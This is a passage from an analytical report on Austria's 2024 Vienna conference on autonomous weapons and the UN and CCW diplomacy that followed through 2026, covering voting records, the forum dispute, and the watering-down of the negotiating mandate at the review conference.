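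For the remaining weapons, Austria's idea of control was close to Moyes's. The operator would need a working understanding of the weapon and an adequate assessment of the setting, and these would determine the limits on time, area, number of attacks and types of target. Austria also wanted a continuing check on any change in how the weapon functions, including changes from machine learning. This would partly address the problem Bilgeri raised about reviews.

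### The text of the chair's summary

Austria issued its summary at the end of the second day. The summary began with the "Oppenheimer moment", and Austria blamed the danger mainly on rivalry between states. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted its warning that "geopolitical tensions" threatened to lead "a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path". Austria wrote that technology should "empower people, not dehumanize them".

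Austria made the very broad claim that handing machines decisions over targets and over life and death "profoundly challenges our global social contract and the UN Charter". The Charter restricts when states may use force, but has no rule on how they choose their targets. The claim makes more sense alongside Austria's warning, in another passage, that autonomous weapons could lower the political threshold for using force.

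That passage also mentioned escalation through "machine-to-machine interaction". The fear is that opposing systems could react to each other faster than people can step in, and turn a false alarm into real fighting. Austria's own submission added the dangers of an arms race and of the weapons spreading to armed groups. Spoljaric had called the potential for proliferation "enormous".

Accountability was another main subject of the summary. Bilgeri said that the law addresses people and cannot hold an algorithm responsible, but that a person can hardly answer for a system nobody can understand or predict. In its submission, Austria proposed that whoever authorises the use of force must be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects.

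The central passage was about the two-tier approach. Klare quoted Austria's finding of a "strong convergence" on prohibiting weapons that nobody can use lawfully "or that are ethically unacceptable", and on regulating all others appropriately. Wide agreement was possible because each government could decide what "ethically unacceptable" covers. A supporter of the ICRC could read the phrase as a ban on targeting people, while another government could read it as adding almost nothing to existing law.

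The written views that governments and intergovernmental groups sent to the UN Secretary-General that spring are one benchmark for judging how closely Austria's summary followed the demands. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, covers 58 of these submissions, including the Vienna summary itself.

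| Demand | Submissions that supported it, of 58 | Austria's wording in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions or regulations of some form | 47 | "strong convergence" on both |
| Human control over the weapons | 36 | "Human control must prevail in the use of force" |
| A legally binding instrument | 35 | "strong commitment" to work for "an international legal instrument" |
| A ban on weapons that target people | 12 | "a most pressing ethical issue" |

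The demand for a ban on weapons that target people had the least support and fared worst. The accounts by Article 36, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch mention no recommendation for such a ban, and these groups are unlikely to have left one out. Article 36 quoted the phrase as "the most pressing ethical issue", but Stop Killer Robots and Automated Decision Research both give "a most pressing", which makes it one serious issue among several. Austria did add a warning that biased data would affect weapons that distinguish between groups of people. Minor had hoped to turn general concerns of this kind into support for a ban.

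The commitment to a treaty was weaker in two ways. Austria promised to work "with urgency" but set no date in that sentence, whereas Spoljaric had asked for a treaty by 2026 and Austria itself called 2026 "an appropriate target date" in its submission. Austria also wrote "legal instrument" without the word "binding". Diplomats would normally take that to mean a treaty, as Stop Killer Robots did, so this omission probably mattered less than the missing date.

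### Who stood behind the summary

Klare names Schallenberg as chair, although Kmentt read out the summary. According to the provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, the closing document was to outline the main points of the presentations and discussions, but the final version also contained a commitment written in the first person plural. Dawn reported that "the group" had affirmed the commitment and that "a global conference" had called for rules. This was misleading because the delegations had not negotiated or voted on the summary. The commitment was made by Austria and any government that later chose to join it.

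Article 36 reported that Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary's "key points". *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, in the campaign newsletter Spoiler Alerts, counted 30 endorsements in the three months after the conference. In August 2024, Automated Decision Research counted 32. New Zealand endorsed the key points, as its diplomats told the CCW's expert group in *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

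Thirty-two states endorsed the summary, less than a quarter of the number that attended. Article 36 counted more than 110 governments that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument. States that did not endorse the summary were not necessarily opponents, since some supporters may have seen no need to sign it when they could send the UN their own views. But the endorsements do not show that most participants shared the commitment. Austria's 2014 nuclear pledge eventually drew about four times as many states, though over a longer period.

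Later in 2024, at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, states and national Red Cross societies could sign a pledge, *Working with Urgency Towards International Regulation*, which repeats Austria's wording of the commitment almost exactly. The pledge is more specific about what to ban, namely weapons that cannot comply with international law and cannot be used with meaningful human control. It does not mention a ban on targeting people, even though the ICRC had made that one of its main demands in Vienna.

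Austria sent the Secretary-General both the chair's summary and its own submission, which gave it two ways to influence the UN report. In the submission it made firm demands as a government, and in the summary it described, as the conference's host, where many governments seemed to agree.

### Geneva or the General Assembly

The conference did not settle where to negotiate. Klare reported that most of the states present shared Aguirre's view, including Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, New Zealand, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Switzerland. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States instead considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

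Klare's first list is a better guide to who wanted a treaty than to where they wanted to negotiate it, since at least four of the twelve states on it were still willing to negotiate in Geneva. In its submission to the UN, Germany asked for an additional protocol to the CCW but warned against "further delay" in the expert group. Chile also wanted a CCW protocol and called the convention the most appropriate framework. Brazil supported more talks in Geneva but wanted states to explore "all avenues of negotiation". The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) lists Peru and Chile among 14 delegations behind a joint submission that proposed a draft protocol to the CCW.

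Of the 58 submissions, 27 described the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum. This did not necessarily mean opposing the General Assembly as a forum. Argentina, for example, called the CCW appropriate but saw advantages in forums with wider membership. Still, Klare's impression that most participants were ready to abandon the CCW was probably too strong. It was based partly on the remarks of panellists, whom Austria had chosen.

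The evidence is stronger for the list of governments that preferred the CCW. Italy called it "by far the most suitable forum". Australia opposed any parallel process and wanted states to agree on how existing law applies before considering new law. It also denied that humanitarian law expressly requires human control over a weapon, which suggests that agreement on this point was weaker than the summary's "must prevail" implied. Canada could not yet see which gaps a treaty would fill. The United States also backed the expert group in its submission.

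Russia and China are also on this side, for different reasons. Russia told the Secretary-General that moving the subject to any other platform, "including the UN", seemed "counterproductive". It welcomed the expert group's new "discussion mandate", although the mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument. In a paper for the CCW's 2024 meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) called the group the "optimal platform" and repeated that existing law was enough. Geneva clearly appealed to Russia because it could take part in the talks there without having to accept a treaty.

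China's position was less negative. In its submission, it defended the CCW and the consensus principle but also proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, and a legal instrument for "acceptable" ones. This looks like the two-tier approach, but how much it would restrict depends on what counts as "unacceptable". China also warned that general prohibitions could undermine states' legitimate defence.

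Defenders of the CCW had better arguments than Russia's. In den Bosch valued the fact that the leading states took part in the talks, and Finland wanted those states to join any agreement too, so that the rules would have "a real impact in practice". Greece valued the convention's balance between humanitarian concerns and military necessity. India warned that parallel sets of rules would fragment the law.

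Supporters of the General Assembly pointed to its wider membership and agenda. Human Rights Watch expected it to give more attention to human rights, proliferation and regional stability than the Geneva talks had. Minor wanted a forum in which "a highly militarised minority" could not block progress. Like Bilgeri, she also warned that without agreed rules, the countries that use autonomous weapons would set the norms.

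That argument against the Geneva talks is strong, because decisions there need consensus, so a government can delay the rules while it continues to build the weapons. But it does not show that the General Assembly would produce a treaty those governments would join. A Finnish official and a campaigner like Minor could agree on the facts and still choose different forums because they disagreed about whether a treaty without the main military powers was worth having.

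Austria tried to avoid choosing between forums. Kmentt said in 2026 that a single forum was not enough and that Austria was also active in the Human Rights Council. Resolutions in the General Assembly could "democratize" the debate and press the expert group for results. Such pressure was more likely to work on a government like Italy's, which had not yet taken a position on a treaty, than on Russia's, which had voted against the first resolution in 2023.

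## What followed at the United Nations, 2024 to 2026

After the conference, Austria kept working on the issue in New York and Geneva. It won large majorities in the General Assembly for resolutions that placed few demands on states. It also asked for treaty negotiations in the CCW, but states there agreed only to two more years of talks.

### The Secretary-General's report

In the summer of 2024 Guterres published the report (A/79/88) that the Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. The submissions behind it included the Austrian chair's summary of the Vienna conference, so the conference fed directly into UN work, as Austria had planned.

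Guterres summarised what governments and others had written, then added his own conclusions. He saw widespread concern about how autonomous weapons could affect warfare and the law, and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. The treaty would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

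This is the two-tier approach. Guterres had called for much the same treaty in 2023, before the Vienna conference, and the submissions gave him better evidence of support for it. He was firmer about the date than Austria's summary was. His proposed prohibitions were narrower, because they left out weapons that are lawful but "ethically unacceptable".

### The votes in New York

That autumn, Austria and 27 co-sponsors proposed a second resolution (Human Rights Watch, 2024), which the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024. Like the first, it did not mandate negotiations, but it provided for informal consultations in New York in 2025. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots welcomed these as the first talks that would include all states.

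The figures below give the votes for, against and abstaining.

| Year | First Committee | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The rise in the Assembly from 152 votes in favour to 166 is weak evidence that opinion changed. Only 167 states took part in the 2023 vote, on the Friday before Christmas, compared with 184 a year later.

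Some large countries changed their votes. India voted against the 2023 resolution and abstained in 2024. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, the first after Donald Trump returned to office. On the day of the 2025 committee vote, the United States and Russia also opposed two other resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia voted against the autonomous weapons resolution in all three years, and China abstained in the first two.

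Human Rights Watch lists several countries close to Russia among those that abstained in 2024: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The first four gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty, so their abstentions probably reflected fear of invasion more than doubts about human control.

On 12 and 13 May 2025, 96 states attended the New York consultations, far fewer than the 144 in Vienna, although nearly every government has diplomats in New York. The Assembly had ordered the consultations, which gave them the formal standing that Vienna lacked, but they could not start negotiations either.

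Austria and 30 co-sponsors then presented a third resolution, which the First Committee approved on 6 November 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the text still did not reflect most countries' wish for a treaty. The Assembly only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges" and did not order more consultations. It also asked CCW members to finish the elements they were drafting, "with a view to future negotiation".

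Austria seems to have chosen this modest text to avoid competing with the expert group. Abstentions in the Assembly fell from 15 to 7, so the caution may have reassured some doubters. But the United States opposed the resolution, even though it directed work towards the CCW, the forum Washington had long preferred. The United States, Iran and Russia also asked for votes on the text, including some on single paragraphs. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows that even the least popular paragraph passed the Assembly by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions.

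The co-sponsors overlap with the network Austria had built before Vienna and include four hosts of the regional conferences. But only six of the twelve states that Klare had placed in the treaty camp at Vienna sponsored the 2025 text. Germany, Pakistan and South Africa did not. A government can vote for a resolution without sponsoring it, so this does not prove that the other six had lost interest. Stop Killer Robots linked the resolution to the May consultations and did not mention the Vienna conference.

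In autumn 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large majority. By then attention had moved to Geneva, where the expert group's mandate was running out.

### The expert group's text

CCW members had given the group its mandate in November 2023, five months before the Vienna conference, so the conference did not start this work. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a "sufficient basis" for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later more than 70 states, just over half of the CCW's 128 members, took that position.

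SIPRI reported in its 2026 yearbook that states were still arguing over the word "lethal", which China, the United States and others wanted to keep. Delegates also discussed at length the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which leaves more room for interpretation than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want. In March 2026 Ambassador in den Bosch told Reuters (2026) that governments would be "overtaken by technological developments" if they waited.

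When he opened the group's last session on 31 August, he reminded delegates that they had to produce a set of elements, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript (2026). On the last scheduled day, three diplomats told Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. The group ran over by a day and adopted a non-binding text on Saturday 5 September.

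The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That figure is the number of parties to the convention, not the number of governments that want a treaty.

Løvold called the group's report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an agency report in Geo News, described the text more hopefully, as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. Both descriptions can be right, since even a weak text made the lack of a definition a poorer reason to wait. At the review conference in November, Russia objected on grounds other than the lack of a definition.

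### The Review Conference

CCW members had expected trouble there. Reaching Critical Will (2025) noted a year earlier that hardly any delegation seemed willing to preside, which was unsurprising because some states had used procedural arguments to block debate at past meetings.

The conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that the dispute was about observers' rights, particularly when the European Union could speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that many delegations considered the EU hypocritical for speaking forcefully about Ukraine but saying little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. The dispute was not about autonomous weapons.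 Members never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they held the whole week's talks informally.

Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty. Guterres supported the idea in a video message, and so did the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Løvold, who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, recorded what happened to the wording after that.

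| Time | Task proposed for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | The main words in brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to "specify" and "codify" existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
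| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words they have not agreed on. Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework with five protocols attached.

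The change from "protocol" to "instrument" seems more serious than the change of verb, which got most of the attention afterwards. A protocol binds the states that join it, whereas an "instrument" can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration. The treaty's supporters gave up "protocol" during Friday night to keep Russia and the United States on board, and then lost "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" as well. Løvold's headline blames both powers for the outcome, but the article names only Russia as objecting to "prohibitions and restrictions", and Rauf also said that the prohibitions were removed at Russia's insistence.

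The word "elaborate" does not necessarily rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in December 2024. But states had named a convention as the goal of that process from the beginning, while in Geneva they left open what kind of document they were drafting. Any one of the states in Geneva can also still block the document's adoption as a protocol.

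### The reasons Russia and the United States gave

Both governments argued that existing law is enough, Reuters reported in March. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) calls the Russian idea of human oversight "minimalist". In November the head of the Russian delegation reportedly also said that Moscow had sent no instructions to agree to any negotiations, which is a procedural obstacle rather than an argument against a treaty. Løvold reported that other delegates suspected this was a tactic.

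The Russian Foreign Ministry has praised the CCW as the best forum, which is hard to reconcile with blocking the agenda of the convention's own review conference, unless Russia values the veto most. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported a simpler explanation from advocacy groups, that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. This is plausible, but neither government gave it as its reason.

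### Achievement or failure

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The best support for her view is that Russia and the United States accepted each expansion of the group's task, from "possible measures" in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself.

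The campaigners compared the decision with what most states had wanted at the start of the week. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result "an empty agreement". Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, blamed diplomats for being "very slow".

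The campaigners have the better case when judged by Guterres's own deadline. He had first wanted negotiations finished by 2026. By the time of the review conference, the Associated Press was describing 2026 as the deadline for starting them, and states missed that too. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year. Whether Nakamitsu's reading proves right depends on what the group does with its new task in 2027 and 2028, and the events of that Friday night make it hard to be optimistic.

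Neither the Associated Press nor Løvold connected the week in Geneva with the Vienna conference, although Austria was one of the seven states behind the proposal. Campaigners were still using Schallenberg's slogan, however. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported their warnings that the world was "approaching" an Oppenheimer moment, whereas Schallenberg had said in his speech two and a half years earlier that it had already arrived.

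### Austria after Schallenberg

The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, gave its 2024 Arms Control Person of the Year award to Schallenberg and the Austrian foreign ministry for their work on autonomous weapons, including the Vienna conference. The association's supporters choose the winner in an online vote, so the award indicates how people who follow arms control saw the conference, not how it affected governments.

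Schallenberg left office in March 2025, when a coalition of conservatives, social democrats and liberals took over. The new foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, leads the liberal party, NEOS. Austrian policy on autonomous weapons barely changed. Under her, the ministry presented the 2025 resolution in New York and joined the proposal for negotiations in Geneva.

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the review conference ended, the foreign policy committee of the Austrian parliament voted unanimously for a binding international ban on autonomous weapons that lack human control over critical functions, especially choosing targets and using force. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026), a parliamentary press release, says the motion also asked the minister to work for international rules on all other autonomous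 weapons and for a common EU position. The motion referred to Austria's pioneering role, but the press release does not mention the Vienna conference.

The parties disagreed about whether Austria should also pass its own law. The Greens wanted a national ban on fully autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and select and attack people, which is close to what the ICRC had asked for in Vienna. Gudrun Kugler, a conservative, said the coalition agreed with practically all of the Greens' core demands but had doubts about Austria acting alone. David Stögmüller of the Greens replied that Austria needed a national ban to be credible abroad, and claimed the resistance came from a single section of the defence ministry. The far-right Freedom Party was willing to support both motions.

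Stögmüller had a point about credibility. Austria has spent years asking larger countries to give up weapons they expect to need, and a national ban would show that it was willing to do the same. But a ban in a small neutral country would put no pressure on Russia or the United States, and parliament would have to define in law which weapons it covered, which states in Geneva had found very hard. Meinl-Reisinger told the committee that the subject was already a core theme of Austrian foreign policy and that AI in weapons raised the question of who is ultimately responsible for a military operation.
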